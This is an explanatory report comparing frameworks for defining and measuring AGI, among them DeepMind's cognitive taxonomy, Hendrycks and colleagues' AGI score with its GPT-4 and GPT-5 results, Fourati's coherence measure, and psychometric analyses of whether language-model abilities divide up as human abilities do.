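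#### Text as a sense

People take in text by seeing it, hearing it read aloud or touching braille. A language model receives text more directly. Software divides the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. Burnell and colleagues treat this as a separate form of perception, alongside vision and hearing. They note that it loses information, as any sense does, and that this shows in models' trouble with spelling and in how easily small changes to a text can cause errors.

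Burnell and colleagues include text perception, although it is not a human function, because so much of today's AI depends on it. They describe it as an easier version of reading, since the system doesn't have to pick out letters and words from an image. They require an AGI, at minimum, to understand a text as well as a person who reads it on a page. The comparison covers only comprehension, regardless of how the words arrive. The taxonomy also lists understanding computer code under text perception.

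The first version of the taxonomy covers touch, smell and the sense of temperature only briefly because their importance for intelligence is unclear, though they could be useful to a robot that cooks.

### Comparing the list with the AGI score

Hendrycks and colleagues also use ten categories, but reasoning is the only heading the two lists share. The table shows where each list places the main functions.

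| Function | AGI score (2025) | DeepMind taxonomy (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | Its own ability | Part of memory |
| Reading and writing | Its own ability | Split between perception and generation |
| Mathematics | Its own ability | Part of reasoning and of problem solving |
| Reasoning | Its own ability | Its own faculty |
| Working memory | Its own ability | Part of executive functions |
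| Long-term memory | Two abilities, storage and retrieval | One faculty, memory |
| Learning | Mostly part of memory storage | Its own faculty |
| Vision and hearing | Two abilities | Part of perception |
| Making images | Part of visual processing | Absent, as something people can't do directly |
| Planning and mental flexibility | Part of reasoning | Part of executive functions |
| Attention | No ability of its own | Its own faculty |
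| Metacognition | Absent, except for avoiding made-up answers | Its own faculty |
| Social cognition | Spread across knowledge, vision and reasoning | Its own faculty |
| Movement | Absent, except for moving a mouse pointer | Part of generation |
| Speed | Its own ability | Not a faculty, but a measure for every task |
| Creativity | No ability of its own | Not a faculty |

Both lists cover knowledge, language, mathematics, reasoning, planning, memory, vision, hearing and working out what others think. This agreement is some evidence that these functions belong in the criterion, but the two groups did not reach it independently. Both started from research on people, and Burnell and colleagues knew the earlier list, which they cite among efforts that don't cover all of human cognition.

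Some differences between the lists are only in how they group abilities. Both lists include mathematics, so both sets of testers would give a system mathematical problems. The grouping matters when the results are summarized. Mathematics and speed together make up a fifth of the AGI score, but neither has its own heading in a DeepMind profile. A system that is very fast and good at mathematics but weak at most other things would therefore look better on the AGI score than in a DeepMind profile.

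Disagreements about what to include matter more, because if no one tests a function, there is no result to recover. Hendrycks and colleagues mention attention when they define reasoning and working memory, but none of the abilities on their list isolates it. They also don't list the ability to judge one's own confidence, which is part of metacognition. Suppose two systems each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. One is equally sure of every answer, while the other flags most of its 20 errors as doubtful. The second system has much better metacognition and would be safer to rely on, but a tester who counted only correct answers would give them the same score.

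Hendrycks and colleagues cover social cognition only partly. They place empathy under common-sense knowledge, the recognition of emotions in faces under vision, and theory of mind under reasoning. Their list has no entry for cooperation or negotiation, so a system might pass all three social items and still be unable to reach a compromise in a meeting.

The lists also differ on what people can do. Hendrycks and colleagues require an AGI to synthesize images and short videos. Burnell and colleagues give direct image generation as an example of something AI systems can do and people can't, since a person who imagines a scene still has to draw or film it. On Burnell and colleagues' view, the AGI score includes an ability the human mind lacks but leaves out control of a body, which nearly everyone has. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skill because they want to measure the mind, not the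 quality of its sensors and limbs. But coordinating a movement takes mental work even when the limbs work perfectly.

The lists differ partly because they came from different sources. CHC theory has no broad ability for attention, planning or metacognition, though experimenters have studied all three for decades. There are also fewer ready-made tests for these three. Burnell and colleagues announced a contest to design new tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The AGI score has no separate heading for any of the five.

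### Do the categories exist?

Both lists depend on the assumption that words such as "memory" and "attention" correspond to real divisions of the mind. Philosophers and neuroscientists debate this assumption under the name of cognitive ontology, the question of what kinds of mental process exist. One word might cover several unrelated processes, or two words might name the same process.

Even the classic dissociation between short-term and long-term memory is in dispute. Some researchers think the brain has no separate store for short-term memory. On their view, someone who holds a phone number in mind is keeping digits from long-term memory active, while a further mechanism tracks their order. *Verbal Working Memory as Emergent from Language Comprehension and Production* discusses a related view, that short-term memory for words arises from the processes for understanding and producing language.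 Critics of such theories usually cite the patients who could repeat only two digits. Defenders reply that these patients are too rare to be reliable evidence and may have had subtle language problems that the original tests missed.

Bormann, Seyboth and colleagues (2025) tried to answer both replies in *A double dissociation between memory span and word processing among neurological patients*. Nine of the ten patients they tested had poor immediate memory for digits, letters and words, but perceived, understood and produced words normally. The researchers also reported the reverse pattern and concluded that short-term memory for words is a separate function. Steve Majerus, Nelson Cowan and Klaus Oberauer, who favor the view without separate stores, criticized this conclusion. Bormann (2026) defended it in *Both dissociations need to be considered*, while agreeing that dissociations in patients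 need careful scrutiny. Specialists still disagree about whether short-term memory is a separate function, more than half a century after Warrington and Shallice's work.

Long-term memory may also comprise several functions. *The Cognitive Connectome in Healthy Aging* analyzed 47 measures from 334 people, after adjusting for age and general knowledge. Verbal memory formed one cluster, and visual memory fell into another with visuospatial tests. Procedural memory had almost no connection with either. One method put it in its own cluster, while another merged it with processing speed. These clusters are based on differences between people, so they have the same limits as factors.

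Attention is also hard to define. Burnell and colleagues separate attention that a system directs toward its goals from attention drawn by something in the environment. One of the papers they cite for the second kind describes this distinction in its title as "a failed theoretical dichotomy". They also acknowledge that many psychologists count goal-directed attention as an executive function, and that working memory combines memory, attention and sometimes reasoning. If so, a poor score on a working-memory test could reflect a weakness in any of these three faculties.

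Burnell and colleagues reply that they meant the taxonomy as a starting point, not a definitive account of cognition. They expect that some human functions will turn out not to matter for AI and that AI systems will develop capabilities that don't fit the list. Adams and colleagues took much the same position in 2012. A list can be useful even if it doesn't match the mind's true divisions. For example, if a system can't ignore distractions, a test of that ability will reveal it, whatever psychologists eventually decide attention is.

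This is a good defense of using the list to choose tests, but a weaker defense of the ten scores in a cognitive profile, because each score combines results from tests assumed to belong together. If verbal and visual memory are separate functions, an average of the two may not describe either one accurately. Publishing results for every sub-ability would reduce the problem, since readers who reject the grouping could regroup the results without retesting the system.

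## A battery of human tests turned into an AGI score

In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors turned CHC theory into a test for AI. They chose ten abilities, described tasks for each one and made each worth 10% of a total they call the AGI score. A system that scores 100% is an AGI by their definition. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%.

### From CHC theory to test items

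Eight of the ten abilities each correspond to one broad ability in CHC theory. The other two combine several. General knowledge includes specialist knowledge, and speed covers processing speed, reaction speed and a little movement speed. The list omits touch, smell, motor coordination and the sense of one's own movements. Hendrycks and colleagues left out touch and motor skill because they wanted to measure the mind and not the body, but they don't discuss smell. They kept one point for moving a mouse pointer quickly, since an AI can use a virtual mouse without a body.

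Each ability contains narrower ones, and graders award points at that level. Hearing, for example, has four points for transcribing speech, three for the quality of the AI's voice, and one each for distinguishing speech sounds, keeping a rhythm and judging music. The research behind CHC theory supports most of the list, since the appendices match most items to a narrow ability in the theory. They list no match for theory of mind, planning, adaptation, voice quality or avoiding made-up answers, which together carry 11 of the 100 points.

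The standard is a well-educated adult, but the pass marks come from several places. On LogiQA 2.0, a test of logical deduction, a system needs 86%, the published human score. For science, it needs the top grade on the US Advanced Placement exams for high-school students in two subjects, a grade that often puts a student in roughly the top fifth. Other pass marks are round numbers, such as the 80% on SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, that helps earn a system its points for visual reasoning. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that people average 88.9% on part of that test, so a system could pass while doing worse than most people.

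Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every area tested, not just anyone with a college degree. Many well-educated adults would presumably score lower, but the researchers did not give the whole battery to a new group of people or report what a typical graduate would score.

### Grading by hand

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks behind the AGI score and give examples, rather than providing a fixed set of questions for a computer to mark. Anyone can then test a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. They usually treat a pass on an existing dataset as necessary but not sufficient, because a system can do well on a dataset without being able to do the task generally. Developers also sometimes train models on questions very like those in a test, so graders should reword questions and see whether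 the system still succeeds.

This approach keeps the definition usable when old datasets become too easy or leak into training data. It also leaves much to the grader's judgment. The test of word-list recall has a numerical pass mark, but someone testing an AI's voice has to decide whether it sounds "natural and not robotic". Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people will reach different scores, and leave readers to decide whose judgment is reasonable. They also use two private sets of reasoning puzzles, which helps keep the answers out of training data but prevents outsiders from repeating that part of the test exactly.

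### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

The table gives the published results. The first version of the paper gave GPT-5 a total of 58%, one point higher.

| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% | None |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% | None |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% | Half of induction; adaptation |
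| Working memory | 2% | 4% | Most tasks with images or sound |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% | Made-up answers; some fluency tasks |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% | Visual reasoning; scanning a scene; parts of perception and image generation |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% | Speech sounds, rhythm and music; part of voice |
| Speed | 3% | 3% | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
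| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** | |

At least 30 of the 100 points require a system to process images or sound. GPT-4 scored none of these points, and GPT-5 scored at least 12. Much of GPT-5's gain over GPT-4 therefore came from processing images and sound, and most of the rest came from mathematics, reasoning and writing.

#### Mathematics

Mathematics covers five areas: arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. In each, a system earns one point for rudimentary skill and another for proficiency. In probability, the questions for rudimentary skill resemble those on the SAT, a US college admissions test, while those for proficiency come from an undergraduate textbook.

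One of the harder questions concerns an airline that has accepted 12 reservations for a plane with 10 seats. Seven passengers will certainly come, and each of the other five has a 50% chance of coming. The airline will not have enough seats if at least four of those five come. That happens in 6 of the 32 equally likely combinations, so the probability is 18.75%.

GPT-4 earned both points for arithmetic and one each for algebra and probability, while GPT-5 earned all ten mathematics points. Full marks require competition-level algebra and geometry, and multivariable calculus, which many well-educated adults have forgotten or never studied.

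#### On-the-spot reasoning

This ability covers problems that a system can't solve just by applying a familiar method. GPT-4 scored zero, while GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and theory of mind. In a typical theory-of-mind question, Mary takes a can of moldy chips to the checkout, and the system has to work out whether she knows about the mold.

Induction, or finding the rule behind a pattern, is worth four points. Hendrycks and colleagues test it with Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which each puzzle is a grid of shapes with one missing. A system can earn up to two points on puzzles shown as pictures and up to two on puzzles described in text. On each version, it earns one point for reaching the human median and two for reaching the 90th percentile.

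GPT-5 earned two of the four points. Khoja, a co-author of the definition, and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on such puzzles when given a description instead of the picture, and that with descriptions they outperformed most people. Khoja and Hiscott infer that the models' main problem was perceiving the puzzles rather than reasoning about them. If so, a single weakness in vision lowered GPT-5's scores for reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and the ten scores are less separate than they look.

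GPT-5 also missed the single point for adaptation, which is tested with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. In this test, a person sorts cards by the color, shape or number of their symbols. The tester says only whether each choice is right, and the person has to work out the rule. After a while the rule changes without warning, and the person has to notice and find the new one. A system earns the point if it makes fewer than 15 errors.

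#### Long-term memory storage

Hendrycks and colleagues give four points for linking pieces of information, three for remembering the meaning of stories and events, and three for exact recall. One task is to learn the names of several cartoon aliens and recognize them after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. In another, a user tells the AI how to sign off emails to different people, and a week later the AI has to do it without a reminder. An AI might also have to learn an invented cipher and use it two days later when someone mentions the cipher by name.

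Both models scored zero on all of these. Khoja and Hiscott explain that developers freeze a model after training, so it doesn't change with use. They expected ordinary engineering to close GPT-5's other gaps but thought this one would need a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024. Their article's subtitle nevertheless describes AI as "already halfway to AGI". A score of 57% can't support that claim if the ten points for storage are much harder to gain than the six that GPT-5 gained in mathematics.

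### What has changed since GPT-5

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, cites those scores, 27% and 57%, as evidence about "current systems", but they are for models from 2023 and 2025. Other tests suggest which parts of the profile have changed.

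AI models have probably become much better at adaptation. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their card-sorting test as related to ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. Players have to explore each game to work out its rules and goal, then plan how to reach it. According to *Tycho* (2026), the best AI score was 0.51% when the games came out in March 2026, against 100% for people. By late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2% with the standard harness. A model that does well at these games wouldn't necessarily earn the card-sorting point, but the improvement makes GPT-5's score of zero a poor guide to newer models.

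The evidence on memory is harder to interpret. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness for these games lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with this harness and 99.9% with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between steps, according to Buntz's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (2026). Keeping more information during a task evidently helped a lot, but neither result tests whether a model remembers something after two days of other experiences, as the AGI score requires.

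Models' vision has improved but remains a weak point. GPT-5 scored 59.7% on MindCube, a test of keeping track of positions in space, compared with 38.8% for the earlier GPT-4o, according to Khoja and Hiscott. The AGI score requires more than 90%. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues tested 18 newer models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

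The five best models answered 96% to 98% of these questions correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across groups of four closely related questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual questions than with questions about text or symbols. These results can't be converted into AGI points, but they suggest that a 2026 model would still lose some points for vision.

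In 2025, Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A later repost of Khoja and Hiscott's article includes a note from Khoja that newer models had increased confidence in this forecast.

Other researchers have used the ten abilities for different purposes. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) matches them to a scale of how independently an AI can work. It finds no direct counterpart in CHC theory for coordinating with others or for controlling a body, so anyone using the scale would need to add tests of both. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) reduce the ten abilities to two, fluid and crystallized intelligence, to model how relying on AI might affect human thinking. This makes the mathematics manageable,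 but the model no longer represents memory storage separately, the ability GPT-5 lacked entirely.

### How the design affects the total

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities equally because they don't know which matter most in a machine. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, replies that equal weighting is itself a strong claim. The AGI score treats speed and storage as equally important, but a slow system can still learn and reason, while one that stores nothing can't build on its experience.

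Reynolds proposes weights based partly on how strongly each ability correlates with the general factor in people. In an illustrative set, reasoning gets 14%, general knowledge and mathematics 13% each, working memory and reading and writing 12% each, vision and hearing 8% each, storage and retrieval 7% each, and speed 6%. With these weights, GPT-4 would score about 30% and GPT-5 about 64%. GPT-5 gains because the weights favor what it does well. They also reduce the points lost for having no long-term storage from ten to seven, which seems inconsistent with Reynolds's own objection. Storage may be essential to a mind even if differences in storage do little to explain why some people score higher than others.

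Reynolds also wants testers to repeat the tests, since a single session can't show whether an ability lasts. The testers would check whether a system keeps the same strengths and weaknesses when conditions change, retains what someone taught it, and corrects its errors over several attempts. Reynolds imagines a model whose reasoning score falls from 70% to 30% overnight. A delay alone is unlikely to cause such a drop, because a frozen model doesn't lose its ability to reason over time, so changing the test conditions would reveal more.

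The score also caps each ability at 10%, so a system that far exceeds people in mathematics gets the same ten points as one that just passes. Kelly and colleagues mention AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That progress would add nothing to the mathematics score GPT-5 already had. The cap suits a definition based on matching people, because it stops extraordinary mathematical ability from making up for missing memory. But it also prevents the score from tracking progress beyond the human level.

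The illustrative questions are in English, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the questions are not culturally neutral. The knowledge tests include US history, and one popular-culture item asks for the next word of the song "White Christmas". A well-educated adult from another country could lose points for reasons unrelated to intelligence.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their list of abilities is incomplete and that the score doesn't directly predict automation. They also advise publishing the whole cognitive profile, because a total can hide a critical failure.

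### A score that penalizes imbalance

Fares Fourati's *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, also from October 2025, keeps the ten scores but changes how they are combined. Fourati objects that an ordinary average lets excellence in one ability make up for complete failure in another. He instead uses the generalized mean, Mₚ, which raises each score to the power p, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/p. Setting p = 1 gives the ordinary average, and M₀ is defined as the geometric mean. Setting p = −1 gives the harmonic mean, which is the reciprocal of the average of the scores' reciprocals.

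Suppose an uneven system scores 0.81, 0.81 and 0.09 on three abilities, while an even system scores 0.50 on all three. The even system gets 50% whatever the exponent. The uneven system's result depends on p:

| Exponent p | Calculation for the uneven system | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.81 + 0.81 + 0.09) / 3 | 57% |
| ½ | Square roots are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3; their average is 0.7; square it | 49% |
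| 0 | Product is 0.059; take the cube root | 39% |
| −½ | Reciprocals of the square roots are 1.11, 1.11 and 3.33; their average is 1.85; take the reciprocal and square it | 29% |
| −1 | Reciprocals are 1.23, 1.23 and 11.11; their average is 4.53; take the reciprocal | 22% |

A low exponent makes the weakest ability lower the mean more, because a small number has a large reciprocal. The score of 0.09 supplies only 5% of the sum in the ordinary average, but its reciprocal supplies 82% of the sum in the harmonic mean and so largely determines the result. As p falls toward minus infinity, the mean approaches the lowest score.

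Fourati doesn't choose a single exponent. Instead, the coherence measure averages the results for every exponent from −1 to 1, which is the area under the curve of Mₚ divided by the width of the interval:

½ ∫ Mₚ dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

This can be calculated roughly by hand. Straight lines joining the five results in the table form four strips of equal width, with average heights of about 26%, 34%, 44% and 53%. These average 39%, so the uneven system now ranks below the even one, which still scores 50%.

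Fourati applied the measure to the published scores, using the 58% version for GPT-5:

| Model | p = 1 | p = ½ | p = 0 | p = −½ | p = −1 | Coherence measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

GPT-5's geometric mean should be zero, because one of its ten scores is zero. It comes out at 16% because Fourati replaces every zero with one in a million to keep the calculation stable. Fourati describes this floor as a minimum level of competence or measurement noise, but its size is arbitrary and affects the result. GPT-5's coherence score would be about 22% with no floor and about 36% with a floor of 1%, which is still tiny for a hand-graded test.

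Fourati also calculates what would happen if GPT-5's storage score rose from zero to 30% and nothing else changed. The ordinary average would rise by three points, while the coherence score would more than double, to about 55%. Fourati takes this to show that repairing one severe weakness can make a whole system more robust. But the increase follows from the formula, and Fourati didn't test whether a model with some long-term memory becomes more reliable at anything else.

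### When a penalty is justified

The best reason to penalize imbalance is that many tasks need several abilities at once. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that understanding a film takes hearing, vision and working memory. Suppose each score in the three-ability example is the chance that the ability works, and a task needs all three. The uneven system would succeed 0.81 × 0.81 × 0.09 = 5.9% of the time, and the even system 0.5³ = 12.5%. But if each task needed only one ability, chosen at random, the uneven system would succeed 57% of the time and the even system 50%. The right penalty therefore depends on how often real tasks combine abilities, which Fourati doesn't measure.

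Fourati also appeals to human psychology, where abilities correlate and severe imbalance often goes with impairment. But correlations between people don't show how much one ability can make up for another in a machine, and they don't always show it in a person. Someone who scored zero on auditory processing because of deafness, and full marks on everything else, would have an ordinary average of 90% but a coherence score of about 38%. Few people would accept 38% as a measure of that person's general intelligence.

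As further support, Fourati notes that GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of difficult visual puzzles on which two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. GPT-4's 7% is also close to its 6% on a different reasoning test. This is weak evidence, because a percentage on a puzzle test depends on how hard the puzzles are, and two pairs of similar numbers could easily be a coincidence. Also, GPT-5's coherence score is low mainly because the model stores nothing between sessions, and the puzzles don't require it to.

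The definition gives a simpler reason to care about imbalance. If an AGI must match a well-educated adult in every ability, a system that scores zero in any of them isn't an AGI, whatever its average. A grader can see that from the profile without choosing an exponent. Fourati's measure is more useful for comparing systems that all fall short, if its users also publish the ordinary average, as Fourati recommends, and state the floor they chose.

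## Whether AI systems' abilities divide up as human abilities do

The AGI score is based on a few tasks for each ability. People who do well on one of these tasks tend to do well on the others, but machines may not, so measuring a machine's ability may take more tasks. The human name for the ability may also not fit what the machine can do.

Psychologists often test short-term memory by asking people to repeat a row of digits. A language model can copy hundreds of digits from its context window, but that doesn't show that it can keep a running total. A model that scores very well on the digit test therefore may not have the ability that "short-term memory" refers to in humans.

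### The condition for comparing two groups

Psychologists face a similar problem when they take a test designed for one group and give it to another, such as speakers of a different language. They can safely compare the two groups' scores only if the test has measurement invariance, which means that it measures the same thing in both groups and does so equally well. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, use a formal definition from 1993:

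F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the test score, ξ is the underlying ability, y is any level of that ability and g is the group. F gives the chances of each possible score. The equation holds if individuals of equal ability have the same chances of each score, whichever group they belong to.

A test can easily break this condition. Suppose that, apart from random noise, people with ability ξ score 50 + 10ξ on a test and machines with ability ξ score 70 + 2ξ. A person who scores 70 then has an ability of 2, while a machine with the same score has an ability of 0. Because the loadings (10 and 2) also differ, a gain of four points means that ability has risen by 0.4 in a person and by 2 in a machine.

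Researchers sometimes settle for a weaker condition, metric invariance, which requires only that the loadings be equal. This lets them compare the gap between two machines with the gap between two people, but not a machine's level with a person's. The claim that an AI matches people is about levels, so testing it requires the stronger condition.

Sühr and colleagues illustrate a failure of invariance with a personality questionnaire. One item asks people whether they are inventive and find clever ways to do things. Among 470 people, this item had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait accounted for 36% of the variation in their answers. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the questionnaire 100 times, the loading was 0.25, so the trait accounted for about 6% of the variation, and the item loaded almost as strongly on neuroticism. GPT-4 also gave the same answer every time to 18 other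 items, which the researchers had to leave out.

This example treats 100 runs of one model as 100 people, which Sühr and colleagues concede is disputable. But other models have shown related problems. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which three models tended to agree both with statements indicating a trait and with statements indicating its opposite. Their answers could still score well on a standard check of internal consistency, so a good score on that check doesn't prove that the test measures the intended trait.

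The definition also assumes that both groups have the trait. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr et al., 2023) concludes that when invariance fails, either the models don't have the human trait or the test measures something else in them.

### Factor analyses of language models

Researchers have studied whether cognitive abilities group together in machines as they do in people by treating each language model as one member of a sample and looking for factors in the models' test scores. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analyzed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. Ryan Burnell later became the first author of DeepMind's taxonomy.

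Three factors accounted for 82% of the variation. The researchers named them comprehension, reasoning and language modeling (predicting the next word in a text). CHC theory has no broad ability like language modeling. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modeling (−0.50), so training can evidently improve one ability while weakening another.

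The sample of 29 models was small, and the three factors fit the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on a common index for which psychologists usually want at least 0.90. The reasoning factor also depended heavily on two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT, which scored 3.6 and 3.1 on a scale where the average is 0. The next-best model scored 1.0, and 23 models scored below 0. A second statistical method produced nearly the same three factors, but it used the same models.

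Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, tested more directly whether AI systems' abilities divide up as human abilities do. They took the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests and assigned three tests to each of four CHC abilities: fluid reasoning, specialist knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge. They then fitted a statistical model with these four abilities under a general factor. The fit failed because some of the estimated variances were negative, which is impossible.

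Some of the correlations didn't match the abilities that the researchers had assigned the tests to. They used HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a scene, and two sets of mathematical problems to measure fluid reasoning. HellaSwag correlated at only 0.45 and 0.58 with those two sets, but at 0.95 with a test assigned to reading. Its assignment to fluid reasoning was debatable, since Burnell's 2023 study had listed it under domain knowledge.

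Ilić and Gignac eventually got an acceptable fit with a general factor and one smaller factor that combined knowledge with reading. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation, compared with typically 40% to 50% in people. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people.

The failure of the four-ability model is limited evidence of a nonhuman structure, because reading and specialist knowledge are hard to separate in people too. Ilić and Gignac cite a study of 6,701 schoolchildren in which the two correlated at 0.91. Their own battery had no tests of vision, short-term memory or speed, and a narrower set of tests tends to produce a stronger general factor. The tests were also long, with a median of 300 questions, which reduces random error and so raises correlations. On the six shortest tests, however, the average correlation was 0.63,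 still higher than in people.

Later studies have also found one dominant dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) found the same percentage for one component across eight tests in Danish. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes an analysis by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto of 77 models on seven benchmarks, in which one component accounted for about 80% of the variation and three for 97%. For people, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts the share explained by one factor at 40% to 60%. The methods differ, so small differences between these percentages mean little.

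A single scale can therefore summarize much of how models differ on common benchmarks, even though GPT-5's profile is jagged, with full marks for mathematics and zero for memory storage. Models can have a strong general factor and still all share the same gaps, because factor analysis detects only differences within a sample. An ability that every model in the sample lacks produces no factor, just as an ability that every person has produces none in human data.

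### Why language models make a poor sample

Language models differ greatly in scale, meaning their size and the computing power and data used to train them. Larger models tend to do better on most tests, and this alone can produce a general factor.

Suppose two abilities are unrelated except that both improve with scale. Each score is the sum of a scale component with a variance of 3 and an independent component with a variance of 1. The scores then have a correlation of 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75, close to what Ilić and Gignac found on average. Among models of the same scale, the correlation would be zero. Age similarly raises the correlations between abilities when psychologists test toddlers and adults together.

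Kearns argues that the general factors in earlier studies were largely stand-ins for model size. In Kearns's data, the average correlation among 19 reasoning tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after adjusting for the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model). Size therefore explains some of the overlap, but much of it remains. Ilić and Gignac similarly found that the number of parameters accounted for about a quarter of the variation in their general factor. These figures don't account for the amount or quality of the training data, so the full effect of scale could be larger.

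An ordinary factor analysis of Kearns's data gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Kearns then tried a model that took account of size and converted the percentage scores to a scale that stretches differences near the top and bottom. In the simplest version of this conversion, a rise from 90% to 98% counts for as much as one from 50% to about 84%. The new model gave three factors instead of one dominant factor, and they accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation.

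Kearns credits this improvement partly to the way the model handles size. But an analysis that converted the scores and ignored size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so most of the change seems to come from the conversion. The conversion also improved the fit, which is a reason to take the extra factors seriously. Still, researchers can get one large factor or three from the same models, depending on how they express the scores, so they cannot say how many abilities a language model has.

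Models also aren't independent in the way that people in a sample are meant to be. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them adapted from very few originals. Ten adaptations of the same model share most of their training and probably many strengths and weaknesses. Ilić and Gignac reduced 3,862 models to 591, partly by removing models with similar names, but models with different names can still be adapted from the same original.

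Kearns adds that developers may release only the models that do well in internal tests, and that the population of models changes quickly. A factor analysis of the models available in 2024 may not describe those of 2026. Psychologists can sample people from an existing population, such as the adults of one country, but nobody has defined an equivalent population of AI systems.

### Rating test questions by the abilities they demand

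Zhou and colleagues developed another method, ADeLe (*Nature*, 2026), that does not need a population. Experts write a scale for each ability, describing increasing levels of demand. A language model then rates each question in a collection of benchmarks by how much of each ability the question demands. Testers can infer a single system's level from where it starts to fail as the demands rise.

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, compare this to the high jump. If an athlete can clear two meters, a coach can predict how the athlete will do at other heights. Knowing that the athlete cleared 85% of past jumps is much less useful unless the coach also knows how high the bar was.

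Prunty and colleagues used the method to profile AI systems for work. They began with 18 capabilities and rated the demand for each from 0 to 5. On their scale for theory of mind, solving a Sudoku puzzle alone is level 0, and noticing from someone's scrunched nose and turned head that they dislike the smell of spoiled milk is level 1. The researchers expect most adults to meet a level-1 demand and only a small minority to meet a level-5 demand, but they set the levels by intuition and don't claim that they match fixed shares of the population.

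#### From right and wrong answers to a profile

For a question that demands only one capability, the statistical model starts with the margin m, which is the system's capability minus the demand. Leaving aside a constant for overall difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−m))

A system with a capability of 3 would answer 73% of level-2 questions correctly, 50% of level-3 questions and 27% of level-4 questions. The researchers infer a system's capability from its pattern of right and wrong answers.

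Most questions demand several capabilities, so the model also needs a rule for combining them. Suppose a system has a margin of 3 for language and −1 for planning. If strength in one fully compensated for weakness in the other, the average margin would be 1 and the chance of success 73%. If only the weakest capability mattered, the chance would be 27%. Prunty and colleagues chose a rule in between, which gives 42%, because it best recovered the known profiles of 20 simulated systems. But they had generated those systems' answers with the same kind of model, so their result doesn't show that real systems combine abilities in that way.

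They also had to reduce the list from 18 capabilities to eight. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rated the questions separately, and their ratings hardly agreed on prospective memory (remembering to do something later) or attention with inhibitory control, so the researchers dropped both. They merged the remaining 16 into eight because many tended to be needed for the same questions. As they acknowledge, this doesn't mean that the merged capabilities are alike. A different set of questions might have produced a different eight.

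#### Strengths and weaknesses of six systems

The researchers tested three Google and three OpenAI models on more than 19,000 questions. The table gives averages for the six models. The estimated level is on the same scale as the demands.

| Capability | Questions that demand it | Accuracy on those questions | Estimated level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (facts) | 99% | 59% | 5.6 |
| Social cognition | 42% | 65% | 4.1 |
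| Language | 100% | 59% | 4.0 |
| Integrating and controlling information | 100% | 59% | 3.7 |
| Episodic memory (past events) | 50% | 56% | 3.2 |
| Planning and simulating actions | 94% | 57% | 2.0 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 92% | 57% | 1.2 |
| Object permanence | 36% | 46% | 0.3 |

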